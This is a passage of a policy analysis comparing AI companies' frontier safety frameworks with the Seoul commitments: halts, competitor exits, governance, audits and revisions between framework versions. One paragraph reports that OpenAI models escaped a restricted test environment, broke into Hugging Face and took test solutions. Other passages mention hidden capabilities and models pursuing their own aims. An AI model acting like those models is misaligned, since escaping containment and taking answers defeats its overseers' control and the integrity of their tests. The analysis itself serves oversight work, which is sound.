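Google DeepMind requires the increase in the likelihood of severe harm to be at an "acceptable level" but doesn't define acceptable. It introduces the conditions for an acceptable risk with "if, for example", so a model could qualify on grounds the framework doesn't list. OpenAI won't deploy a model at its high level until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, but its leadership makes the final decision, "including accepting any residual risks". The text doesn't limit how much risk leadership may accept, so item 3b is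 only partly met.

This judgment can also go out of date when users discover new jailbreaks after a release. Six of the twelve frameworks score 10% or less for checking that mitigations still work. Google DeepMind's safety cases "may be updated" if its monitoring makes that necessary, which leaves the decision to the company.

### Halt commitments as written in 2025

Item 3c covers both development and deployment. METR finds conditions for halting deployment in nine frameworks and for halting development in eight, but only six contain both: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. That is half of the published frameworks and 30% of all signatories.

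The count of six may be too high because it includes Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind makes external release conditional on an approved safety case, which works as a halt on deployment. For development, METR quotes only the conditions under which risk counts as acceptable. A reader has to infer that Google DeepMind would stop development if a model didn't meet them, and that inference is weak because the list of conditions is open-ended. If only explicit halts count, five companies meet item 3c, or a quarter of the signatories.

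SaferAI gives its highest score for halting, 50%, to OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. Meta's promise to stop depends on its "uniquely enable" test, and the other three companies each leave out something different.

| Company | What the framework promises | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Halt development at the critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards | Withdrawal of a model already in use |
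| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Pause training of models as capable as one it cannot secure; withdraw a deployed model as a last resort | A firm immediate stop, since interim measures come first |
| xAI | It "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" | Any duty to do so, and any halt to development |

Another weakness in OpenAI's wording is that, read literally, it ends the halt once the company has "specified" safeguards that would meet the critical standard, even if it has not built them. But elsewhere OpenAI requires additional safeguards during the development of such models, so it probably did not intend the literal reading.

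Before version 3.0 of its framework, Anthropic committed to pausing training unilaterally if it couldn't secure a model's weights. If it could secure the weights but couldn't stop users from abusing the model, it had to withhold the model but could keep training others. This was reasonable for misuse, because an unreleased and well-guarded model is hard to abuse, but it was narrower than the Seoul pledge, which doesn't distinguish between security and misuse. Version 3.0 removed the commitment.

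xAI's score is hard to accept as a measure of conformity. Its promise applies only if a risk is "material and unjustifiable", and even then xAI merely "may" act. METR counts it under halting deployment because of its numerical limits for releasing a model. Microsoft, in contrast, states that if it finds a risk it can't sufficiently mitigate, it "will pause development and deployment" until mitigations catch up. That is nearly the pledge's own wording, yet it scores 25%. SaferAI also looks for a process for pausing and for withdrawing released models, which may explain the lower score. On the checklist, Microsoft meets item 3c and xAI does not.

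G42 is also firmer than you would expect from its 25%. If it can't reach the necessary level of security, it "must" pause further development of capabilities, and if it can't reach the necessary level of deployment safeguards, it must restrict deployment. Restricting deployment falls slightly short of halting it, because G42 could still offer the model to selected customers. At the other extreme, NVIDIA mentions only "mechanisms to pause development when necessary", without saying when a pause would be necessary.

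Stelling and colleagues cite the view that overly rigid commitments can distort risk assessment, which is an argument for keeping halts flexible. If a crossed threshold automatically stops a company's main project, everyone involved has a reason to conclude that the model hasn't crossed it. Discretion doesn't remove this incentive, because the same people face the same commercial pressure when they decide whether to use their discretion. The signatories had also already promised at Seoul to halt, so the argument came too late for them.

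### Exits when competitors lack safeguards

Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2025 frameworks have clauses about competitors, and Google DeepMind's has a similar one. Anthropic's clause applies if another developer reaches a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic reasons that its own contribution to the risk would then be small, so it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". If it did, it would also acknowledge the overall level of risk, including from its own models, and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

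Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework allows the company to justify deploying a model on the grounds that it adds little to the risk competitors already cause. Security below the recommended level can also be adequate if it matches what others apply to similar models. Google DeepMind recommends level 4 security for a model that automates AI research, but adds that the whole field must adopt it.

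#### Whether such exits fulfil the pledge

A framework that lets a company drop a safeguard whenever a competitor lacks it may not fulfil the pledge at all. The promise to halt that companies made at Seoul has no exception for competitors who do worse. A company with such a framework has said what it intends to do, which is useful to know, but it hasn't made the commitment it signed. The same objection applies to Meta's condition that security be "commercially practicable". It would be more honest to call these safeguards expectations.

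The companies' best reply is that the pledge lets them define thresholds by almost any factor, including estimates of risk. If a company defines its threshold from the start as the risk it adds to what already exists, comparing itself with competitors is part of applying the threshold, not an exception to it. This reply works better for Google DeepMind, which builds the comparison into its test of acceptable risk, than for Anthropic, whose capability thresholds don't mention competitors. If Anthropic lowered its safeguards, the model would still be over the same threshold, with less protection than the policy normally requires. On a strict reading, that conflicts with item 3b.

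#### The cost to careful companies

An example illustrates the Frontier Model Forum's argument about careful companies, which Stelling and colleagues report. Suppose two companies have equally capable models, and one delays its release for six months to build protections against misuse while the other releases at once without them. People who want help with a weapon will use the unprotected model, so the delay prevents little harm, and the careful company loses customers and perhaps influence over how the industry develops.

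That reasoning is fairly strong for misuse. It also applies to some extent to theft, because a thief can steal from whichever company has the weakest security. It fails for loss of control, because a competitor's badly supervised model doesn't make a company's own model safer, and each badly supervised model adds a separate risk. A clause limited to misuse would therefore be much easier to defend than one that covers every threshold.

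An exit clause is also easier to defend if the company has to announce when it uses the clause. Anthropic's promise to acknowledge the risk and lobby for regulation would give outsiders some warning and make the clause embarrassing to use. The wording that METR quotes from Google DeepMind on matching other companies' security includes no such duty, so the company could settle for weaker security without the public finding out.

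## What the texts say on accountability, transparency and external input

Paragraphs VI to VIII of the Seoul commitments, on internal accountability, public reporting and outside involvement, largely determine whether anyone would notice if a company quietly weakened a safeguard.

METR finds accountability provisions in all twelve published frameworks, but it counts any stated intention to set up oversight. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI score how detailed the provisions are, and their median score for governance is 20%. Anthropic scores highest, at 49%, and Cohere lowest, at 7%. A composite of the best provisions would score 75%, so most of what SaferAI looks for already exists in some company's framework. Having a leading model doesn't seem to raise a company's score. Google DeepMind (12%), Meta (15%) and xAI (16%) are all below the median, while G42, whose framework SaferAI helped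 to write, gets 38%.

### Assigned roles

Paragraph VI leaves the choice of posts to the company and does not require any particular officer or committee. Judging by the passages that Stelling and colleagues quote, at least seven of the twelve companies name a specific post or body: Anthropic, OpenAI, G42, Microsoft, Amazon, Naver and Cohere. At Amazon, if tests show that a model has crossed a threshold, the testing team must report it to the senior vice-president for the team that developed the model, the Chief Security Officer and legal counsel. Magic mentions only "an internal team", and Google DeepMind, which removed the names of its councils in 2025, refers to an "appropriate governance function".

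Anthropic gives the fullest description of an executive risk officer, which it calls the Responsible Scaling Officer. It scores 75% for having such an officer, while eight companies score 0%. The post remains in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. The officer approves decisions to develop or deploy a model, checks major contracts against the policy, and oversees its implementation, "including the allocation of sufficient resources". That phrase closely follows paragraph VI of the Seoul commitments, and few other companies mention resources.

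It isn't clear whether the officer is meant to take risks or to challenge the people who take them, two roles that banks usually separate. Stelling and colleagues noticed the same weakness in the 2025 version. Under version 3.4 the officer approves releases, decides how to interpret the policy, and receives reports that someone has broken it. An officer who has approved a release has a reason to prefer an interpretation that allowed it. Anthropic partly addresses this by letting staff report anonymously to an executive who doesn't answer to the officer. If a report concerns the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member.

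### Checks inside the company

Anthropic's second body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, is less involved in the company's daily business. Its trustees, whom Anthropic describes as financially disinterested, can elect members of the board and, over time, appoint a majority of it. Under version 3.4, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the decision about a model's risks and then inform the board and the Trust. But if the decision relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models already pose similar risks, the board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report, a regular public assessment of how dangerous Anthropic's models are.

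A veto makes sense here because comparisons with competitors are the easiest way to justify weaker safeguards. But Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months rather than with each release, so a model could be in use before the trustees vote. Since Anthropic issued version 3.2 in April 2026, the trustees have also been able to request an external review of a Risk Report, and they must approve the reviewers.

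OpenAI has two layers of checks. Staff compile one report on what a model can do and another on the planned safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, reviews them, judges how much risk would remain, and recommends next steps to OpenAI's leadership, which makes the decision. A committee of the board, the Safety and Security Committee, can then demand information, reverse the decision or order a different course. SaferAI gives both bodies 90%, the highest scores on their criteria.

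OpenAI's leadership can make decisions without the advisory group's participation. The board committee is therefore the only body that can overrule the leadership, and it steps in only "where necessary". A committee that has to intervene is a weaker check than one whose approval the company needs before a release, because directors may hear about a problem late or hesitate to stop a launch that is already under way. Naver's arrangement is stronger on paper because its board or risk management committee makes the final decision. Naver still gets only 18% for governance overall, so a framework can have a strong rule about who makes the final decision and very little other governance.

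G42's Frontier AI Governance Board is a management committee made up of the Chief Responsible AI Officer, the Head of Responsible AI, the Head of Technology Risk and the General Counsel. It receives detailed test results at least every six months. G42 scores 90% for having a management risk committee, while nine companies score 0%. The committee includes both legal and technical staff, but all four members work for the company whose models they review.

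Internal audit is the largest gap. Internal auditors are employees who check whether the company's controls work and who are not responsible for managing the risk. Seven of the twelve frameworks score 0%: those of OpenAI, Meta, Amazon, NVIDIA, Magic, Naver and Cohere. Microsoft scores highest, at 50%, because it places its framework under the company's general governance procedures, "including independent internal audit". It's unclear whether the auditors would examine the risks or only check whether staff had followed the procedure.

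The Seoul commitments don't mention internal audit, so these zeros are not breaches. Paragraph VI does require companies to review their governance continuously, and Microsoft's promise to review its framework every six months fits that requirement well. Large listed companies such as Amazon, Meta and NVIDIA almost certainly employ internal auditors despite their zeros, but their frameworks don't give those auditors any role in checking AI risk.

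Of these bodies, only Anthropic's officer and Trust are firmly documented as still existing in the second half of 2026. In December 2025, METR still listed the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework as current and quoted the advisory group's role in approving threat models. The evidence for G42's board and Microsoft's audit provision also comes from their 2025 frameworks. Companies can rename or dissolve a committee quickly, so anyone relying on these provisions should check the latest text.

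### Public reporting and reports to governments

Paragraph VII makes public reporting the default. Companies may withhold information that is risky to publish or commercially secret, but they are still expected to share it with trusted actors such as their home government. A company therefore needs to promise public reporting and have a way to give sensitive details to the government. The table compares how five companies handle these two requirements, with scores from Stelling and colleagues.

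| Company | Reporting to the public | Score | Sharing with governments and other companies | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Summaries of evaluation results | 75% | Notice to the US government when a model needs more than ASL-2 protection | 90% |
| OpenAI | Scope of tests, results and reasons for release, for major deployments | 75% | Work with governments, without specifying what it will share | 10% |
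| G42 | Risk areas and model documentation | 50% | "More detailed information" for the government of the United Arab Emirates | 90% |
| Amazon | Risk areas and model documentation | 50% | Threat information for agencies and other developers | 75% |
| Google DeepMind | Capabilities it tracks | 25% | "Aims" to tell authorities if a model crosses a threshold and poses a material risk to public safety | 50% |

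OpenAI promises to publish a good deal about each major release but doesn't commit to alerting anyone when a model reaches its critical level. Google DeepMind aims to alert the authorities in some cases but doesn't promise to publish evaluation results. OpenAI is closer to what paragraph VII requires, because a private warning can replace publication only for information that the exception covers. But the private warning may matter more for public safety, because a system card published on release day comes too late for a government that needs time to prepare.

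Because of the exception, readers often can't tell whether a company has a good reason for its silence. Anthropic partly addresses this in version 3.4 of its policy, which says it will disclose every redaction in a public Risk Report and aim to give a brief reason for each. The policy allows redactions to protect intellectual property and doesn't require Anthropic to weigh that against the public's interest, although the pledge does. But Anthropic asks its outside reviewers to judge whether the redactions balance the two reasonably, which is close to the pledge's test.

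The Risk Reports go well beyond a promise to publish results. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) spends more than sixty pages on the danger that a model might pursue its own aims. It includes a section on the limits of the analysis, such as the possibility that models have stronger hidden capabilities than the company believes. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research centre on AI governance, points out that the reports also give Anthropic a way to signal that risk across the industry is unacceptably high, even if the company decides to proceed. Such a signal would be useful, but it would not satisfy the halt commitment.

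xAI shows how little a promise to publish can be worth. It scores 75% for public risk reporting, level with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Stelling and colleagues, it released its Grok 4 model without a model card (another name for a system card), although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. xAI could reply that its framework was still a draft, though an overdue one, when it released Grok 4 in July 2025.

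### Outside audits and tests

Three companies make substantial promises about outside checks, and each promise covers something different.

| Company | Who checks what | Main limit | Score for external audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | External auditors verify each year that the company complies with its framework | Outside advice on tests and safeguards only "as deemed appropriate" | 90% |
| Anthropic | A third party reviews, about once a year, whether the company followed its main procedures | Excludes "substantive outcomes" | 75% |
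| OpenAI | Third parties validate security controls and stress-test safeguards | Testing of safeguards depends on OpenAI finding it necessary and good testers being available | 50% |

Anthropic's reviewer could confirm that the company completed a Risk Report on time and sent it to the trustees, but would not have to assess whether the report's conclusion was right. This limits the review's value, but it is still useful because a missed procedure is easy to prove, while a dispute over how dangerous a model is could last months. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework still limits the review to procedure.

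SaferAI seems to score G42 too far above Anthropic. Like Anthropic's, G42's annual external audit verifies compliance, and G42 doesn't say that the auditors will judge whether its safeguards work. SaferAI marks down G42's internal audits because checking compliance is different from checking that controls are effective, but it doesn't apply the same reasoning to the external audit. G42's actual advantage is that its wording doesn't rule out a broader audit.

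OpenAI's promise of outside testing is substantive, since stress-testing a safeguard can show that it fails. But OpenAI decides when outside testing is necessary, and it doesn't commit to an audit of whether it follows its framework. A company could decide in good faith that it has no time for outside testing before a rushed release, even though such a release might need it most.

#### Freedom to publish the findings

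An outside test does little for the public if the company can suppress the result. None of the twelve companies promised in its 2025 framework to let evaluators write their reports independently and publish them without interference. All twelve, including those that do well on audits, score 0% on this criterion.

Anthropic has since moved some way towards such a promise. Under version 3.4 of its policy, outside reviewers of a Risk Report may not disclose confidential information, but "beyond that will not be restricted in what they can publish". They may also criticise how Anthropic treated them during the review. These protections cover only reviewers of Risk Reports. Anthropic must commission a review only if the Trust requests one, which may be private, or if a report covers a "highly capable" model and omits so much that readers can't judge its conclusions. A model counts as highly capable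 only if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research, which GovAI calls a very high bar.

In October 2026 Anthropic went further than its policy required. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR now has access similar to an employee's and will publish its risk assessments. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that six METR researchers have company computers, office space and internal tools, but can't see customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. It also reports that Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes but can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance, and that METR may state publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

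Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which reviews biological risks, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. The consultancy Faculty, working with Accenture, is in the middle tier and doesn't need approval, according to appdated's *Transparenz versus Geschäftsgeheimnisse*. The same article relays a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI first tried to strictly control what evaluators could publish. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* adds that OpenAI will also allow third parties to evaluate its models, but doesn't give the terms for publishing.

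Anthropic compares its arrangement with banking supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison holds for access but not for independence, because a bank can't choose its examiner or decide how much the examiner sees. Some early evidence suggests that METR does disagree with Anthropic in public. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, METR questioned the methodology of a Risk Report in a recent review but affirmed that the risk was low. Publishing a finding that Anthropic should not have released a model would be a harder test of METR's willingness to disagree.

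### What "if at all" requires

A company can conform without outside scrutiny this extensive. Paragraph VIII requires it to explain how outsiders are involved in assessing risks, judging the framework's adequacy and checking adherence, but the words "if at all" make their involvement optional. On adherence, for example, a company could conform by writing, "Nobody outside the company checks whether we follow this framework."

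None of the passages that Stelling and colleagues quote contains such a sentence, probably because it would be embarrassing to publish. Most companies describe only the outside help they have or might have. Only G42 and Anthropic clearly explain how outsiders check adherence to their frameworks. OpenAI explains who may test its models and safeguards but not whether anyone outside checks that it keeps to its framework, so it only partly meets paragraph VIII. Meta's 2025 framework has the same gap.

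Even Anthropic's explanation looks incomplete on how outsiders help judge whether the framework is adequate. The board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Trust, but the Trust is part of Anthropic's own governance and elects the company's directors, so it doesn't fit easily among the "governments, civil society, academics, and the public" that Paragraph VIII refers to. G42 comes closest to covering all three activities, since outside collaborators also helped it decide which risks its framework should address.

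Some companies use discretionary language, which is harder to classify. xAI writes that it "may" give qualified outside testers or government agencies unredacted versions of its publications, and that it will regularly review its own adherence. xAI should get partial credit at most for this, because paragraph VIII requires the company itself to explain outsiders' role, and "may" leaves open whether they have one. A generous reader could still count the text as an explanation, since it implies that no outsider is certain to check anything.

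Even on this reading, paragraph VIII has a use. A public admission that a company excludes outsiders gives customers, investors and regulators something definite to object to, which a framework that avoids the subject does not. Other parts of the pledge expect some outside scrutiny. Paragraph I asks companies to consider external evaluations "as appropriate", and in the preamble the signatories affirm external red-teaming as a current best practice. A company that excluded every outsider would fall short of these provisions, though their wording is softer.

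Anthropic also maintains a Transparency Hub, a web page that matches its practices to its voluntary commitments, including those made at Seoul. The page lists the UK's AI Security Institute, the US government's CAISI and METR among Anthropic's outside evaluators. It is a legitimate place for the explanation that paragraph VIII requires. But much of the page describes what Anthropic has done or "may" do, so it is better evidence that Anthropic discloses its practices than that it has committed to them.

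### Governance that companies do not publish

Stelling and colleagues accept that a company with a low governance score may have stronger internal arrangements than its published text shows. A company with good practices and a short document would score below one with poor practices and a long document. Lawyers may also advise against detailed promises, since each one could create liability. Stronger internal arrangements are fairly plausible at Microsoft and Amazon, which score only 25% and 21% but have long-established governance of other risks.

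Paragraph VII requires companies to be publicly transparent about how they implement paragraphs I to VI, which includes their governance. The exception for risk and commercial secrets would rarely apply here. Naming the committee that approves a release doesn't help anyone build a weapon, and Microsoft, OpenAI, G42, Naver and Amazon all score at least 75% for describing their governance publicly. Google DeepMind, xAI, Cohere and Magic score 10%. These four may have excellent committees, but they haven't been as transparent about them as they promised.

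Some companies may also promise more than they do. On 16 of SaferAI's 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company outside the five leading developers. Stelling and colleagues suggest that such companies may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out. G42's promised annual audit is a good test. Its framework dates from early 2025, so the auditors should have completed at least one audit by now, and publishing the result would show whether G42 kept its promise.

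Other evidence could show how a company's governance works in practice. Minutes or case studies could show an advisory group delaying a release, or a board reversing one. Interviews with current and former staff could reveal whether anyone listens to the risk officer. Anthropic has made such interviews somewhat easier by promising not to impose non-disparagement terms that would discourage people from raising safety concerns. Evaluators who work inside a company, as METR's now do, could compare its procedures with its daily decisions.

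Companies can also report their own failures. When Anthropic replaced the first version of its policy in October 2024, it disclosed that it had completed one set of evaluations three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. Such admissions are more credible than self-praise, because a company gains little by inventing them. But Anthropic itself chose which failures to report and judged that they all posed minimal risk, and only someone with independent access could check either decision.

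## Comparisons of successive versions of the same framework

A company can publish a framework that conforms to the Seoul commitments and later revise it so that it no longer does. METR finds provisions for updating the policy in all twelve published frameworks, so every company expects to revise its own. The commitments allow changes but require companies to make them public and explain them. A revision can therefore fall short by dropping a required element or by changing one without explaining why.

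The table lists the main revisions from April 2025 to December 2026 and the checklist items they affected.

| Revision | Gained | Lost or weakened | Reasons published |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, beta to version 2 (April 2025) | Reports on safeguards (2) | A standing search for new kinds of risk | Yes |
| xAI, draft to final text (February to August 2025) | Status as an adopted policy | Outside testing of safeguards (5) | Not for the weaker wording |
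| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 (2025) | A threshold for harmful manipulation (1a) | Precise thresholds (1b), firm updates to safety cases (3b), named councils (4) | Not for the weaker wording |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 (February 2026) | Risk Reports (VII), dated safety goals | Unilateral promise to pause (3c) | Yes, at length |
| Meta, 1.1 to the second version (April 2026) | Measurable cyber threshold (1b), named officers (4) | Explicit instruction to stop (3c) | Changes listed, but no reason for dropping "Stop" |
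| Anthropic, 3.0 to 3.4 (by July 2026) | Outside reviews at the trustees' request (5) | Unclear, since two thresholds changed | Changes described in a Risk Report |
| OpenAI, rewrite announced in August 2026 | Nothing yet | Nothing yet | Reasons given, but no new text |

xAI and Google DeepMind both replaced their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were scoring them, which let the researchers compare old and new texts against the same criteria. They found weaker wording at both companies without a clear justification. They accept that a company may have learned that its original commitment was badly calibrated. But without a change log, outsiders can't easily tell that apart from a company backing away from a promise.

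### xAI's draft and final text

In its February 2025 draft, xAI committed to having outside red teams test its safeguards. The August version contains no such commitment. xAI now writes that it "may" give "vetted and qualified" outside testers, or government agencies, unredacted versions of its publications. Readers of an unredacted report can check its reasoning, but they need access to the model to find out whether a safeguard fails.

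In a similar change, xAI no longer commits to notifying law enforcement "immediately" and says only that it "may notify" them. Stelling and colleagues found that "may" had replaced "would" in several commitments, and they lowered xAI's scores for outside checks of its safeguards and tests, escalating problems internally, and sharing information with outside bodies.

xAI has a partial defence, which is that the draft was only a proposal. "Would" described what xAI intended to do if it adopted the policy, and a company can't break a promise it hasn't yet made. But adopting the policy should have turned "would" into "will". The status of the thresholds hardly changed either. In the draft they "could be used" to manage risk, and in the final version, as METR quotes it, they are thresholds that xAI "may utilize". The draft was also all that xAI had to show for its Seoul promise for six months.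 If xAI wants credit for it, the company also owes readers its reasons for departing from it.

The timing makes the missing explanation more important. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, after the draft and a month before the final text. By August, the company could have known how its newest model performed on any test it was considering, so it could have picked limits the model already met. Readers had little evidence for judging whether it did, because there was no change log and Grok 4 had no model card at its release. Stelling and colleagues say that, in general, unexplained changes may matter most when they come close to a high-stakes release.

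### Google DeepMind's version 3.0

Google DeepMind's revision affected more of the checklist. The table compares the wording that Stelling and colleagues quote from the two versions.

| Subject | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 | Item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster AI research | "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" | "substantially accelerating from historical rates" | 1b |
| CBRN weapons | Help with "dual-use scientific protocols" or a "self-replicating CBRN agent" | "uplift in reference scenarios" | 1b |
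| Cyberattacks | Two thresholds with quantitative benchmarks | One shared definition | 1b |
| Safety cases | "will be updated through red-teaming and revisions to our threat models" | "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring" | 3b |
| Monitoring after release | Draws on misuse incidents, further tests, escalation statistics and new threat models | "post-market monitoring" | 3b |
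| Governance | Three named councils | "appropriate governance function" | 4 |

The threshold for AI research lost the most detail. Version 2.0 gave evaluators a period to measure against and an example of how much acceleration would count. The newer wording, "historical rates", could refer to any period. If it includes recent years, when AI tools were already speeding up research, the baseline rises as the tools improve, and a model has to do more to cross the threshold.

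The change to the weapons threshold is more debatable. A reference scenario could describe a whole route to an attack, which is closer to the harm that matters than a kind of task such as "dual-use scientific protocols". The new definition also compares the model with a world without generative AI, so a competitor's release can't shift the baseline. But outsiders can't apply the definition unless they know the scenarios.

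Replacing the named councils is a smaller loss than it looks, because readers of Version 2.0 already couldn't tell which council would decide. It listed the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council "and/or" the Trust & Compliance Council. Readers did at least know which bodies to question. The old list of monitoring sources was useful in the same way, since a journalist or regulator could have asked Google DeepMind for its escalation statistics by name.

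Google DeepMind also added harmful manipulation to its framework in version 3.0, a risk that had no threshold in version 2.0. This is a real gain in scope, although the pledge leaves companies to decide which risks to cover. The same revision allowed the company to weigh a model's risk against the risk competitors already cause.

None of these changes removed a Seoul element, so they would not show up in a check of only whether each element is present. METR's December 2025 catalogue, which covers version 3.0, lists Google DeepMind as having all nine common elements. On the checklist, the company still has thresholds (1a) and a process for when they are crossed (3a), but it now does worse on whether anyone can assess a breach (1b) and on who is responsible (4).

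Google DeepMind may have had good reasons for the change. The 2x figure was only an example, and a company that had tried to measure research speed might well have found it unworkable. Google DeepMind could have explained its reasons in a sentence or two.

### Anthropic's removal of its pause pledge

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, removed the commitment to pause training unilaterally if the company could not secure a model's weights. Stelling and colleagues contrast Anthropic's "extensive public reasoning" for the change with the lack of explanation for the other two revisions, and treat it as evidence that companies can revise their frameworks openly. They also cite the revision to illustrate how much flexibility companies keep.

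#### The argument over unilateral pauses

The case for the change combines the Frontier Model Forum's argument about careful companies with the concern that rigid commitments distort risk assessment. If Anthropic stops and its competitors don't, companies that took fewer precautions will still build the most dangerous models.

Anthropic's chief executive has since argued for limits on the whole industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes principles for legislation and writes that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. A legal requirement would solve the problem of stopping alone, because competitors would have to stop too.

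The critics' strongest point, I think, is one that the word "unilateral" obscures.

The signatories made the Seoul halt commitment jointly, and each relied to some extent on the others to keep it. A signatory that withdraws because the others might not stop makes it more likely that they won't. Anthropic can answer that the joint promise was already weak, because Alibaba Cloud never signed and in 2025 at most half of the published frameworks contained halts for both development and deployment. That describes the problem fairly, but the same argument would excuse every signatory equally.

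#### Whether an explanation is enough

Anthropic fulfilled the duty to give reasons, at least in substance. Whether it also had to keep its halt commitment is a separate question, which depends on whether the pledge's evolution clause lets a company drop an element or only revise it.

Paragraph IV fits much better with a right only to revise. Under that right, Anthropic could have replaced its pause rule but not given up halting. The signatories did not make their promise to halt depend on what others do. Without its unilateral commitment, Anthropic promises at most to stop in some circumstances, such as when competitors also stop. It therefore satisfies the duty to explain but no longer meets a strict reading of item 3c.

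Anthropic had a pause commitment, removed it and published an argument against it, so the argument that a signatory need not repeat its Seoul promise in a framework is especially weak here.

#### What later versions added

Version 3.0 also improved on version 2.2, which had no threshold for misalignment. By July 2026, according to Anthropic's Transparency Hub, the policy's thresholds covered misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, chemical and biological weapons, and automated research. The new list leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons, which Anthropic covers in a separate document written for legal compliance.

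The new policy relies heavily on a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of public goals with target dates. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks for its chemical and biological safeguards at least as well as all outside participants in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early, and removed it from the roadmap on 19 October. The page keeps the goal's original wording next to the explanation, so readers can check the result against it.

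That is a better record of changes than most companies keep for their actual frameworks. But a goal is weaker than a commitment to halt. Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" of reaching this one, and as written, no release depends on reaching it.

Anthropic kept revising the policy during 2026. The table of contents in its August Risk Report lists changes to the thresholds for automating AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, and to redactions, coverage dates and the review of Risk Reports. None of the headings refers to pausing. Describing policy changes in a report published every few months is a sensible way to meet the Seoul requirement for public updates, because readers know where to look.

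### OpenAI's version 2 and the rewrite that followed

OpenAI published its latest revision, version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. In the accompanying note, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company promised a sharper focus on specific risks and stronger requirements for reducing them. It cut the capability levels to two, high and critical, and moved persuasion out of the framework. Google DeepMind added manipulation to its own framework a few months later.

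The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI also introduced Safeguards Reports, which describe a model's protections and assess how well they work, and planned to publish them with each new model. This strengthened item 2. Stelling and colleagues point out that the beta had promised an ongoing effort to spot emerging kinds of risk and add them to those OpenAI tracked. The update dropped this promise, which the pledge doesn't require. By the time of their study, no company scored above 10% for commitments to look for unknown risks, and nine scored 0%.

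#### After the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a restricted environment during an internal cybersecurity test. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that the models used a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and took test solutions from its database. A few weeks later, OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the critical level for cyber capabilities.

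On 18 August, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described the framework as mostly dating back to 2023. The underlying idea of a critical level does date from then, but OpenAI revised the text in 2025.

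There was no sign of a new version by the start of December 2026. OpenAI published a series of posts instead:

- On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra as the company's first model at the critical level for cybersecurity, still linking to the April 2025 framework.
- On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines for documenting safety before the company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward). OpenAI added that it was "working on a framework to codify these practices".
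- On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety reviews before a model moves from research to use by staff, and from there to public release.

In version 2, OpenAI left some safeguards for the critical level unspecified and expected to update the document before any model reached that level. Astra reached it before the update, which matters for item 2. OpenAI had only stated an expectation, so it didn't break a promise, and a lenient reader could count the new safeguards it described in its posts. On a strict reading, the framework was still incomplete for the critical level when OpenAI already had a model there.

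If OpenAI writes its new practices into the framework, the framework will better meet several elements of the commitments. Safety documentation before each major training run would help meet paragraph I, which covers risk assessment during training. Training frontier models without live internet access would be a firm mitigation under item 2. A review before each stage would make the process in item 3a more explicit.

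In the November post, however, OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, whereas under version 2 the group reviews the reports on capabilities and safeguards before leadership decides. The post is a summary rather than a rule, so the wording may mean nothing. If the same "may" appeared in the new framework, it would weaken item 4.

Two other documents are easy to confuse with the rewrite. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, is a separate text for legal compliance. Around the start of December, the company's chief executive and president proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI should surpass human abilities. Under the proposal, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

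That requirement is close to what OpenAI and the other signatories promised in paragraph IV in 2024. The main difference is that OpenAI now wants a common standard, so that careful companies aren't at a disadvantage. It suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist concedes the scores are hard to compare between laboratories. A threshold based on them would therefore be hard to reconcile with item 1b.

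### Changes in practice that the texts miss

Comparing versions shows what a company has written, but its conduct can move in the opposite direction. Stelling and colleagues note that a company might strengthen its internal processes while simplifying its public document, or the reverse. There were examples of both in 2026, one of them disputed.

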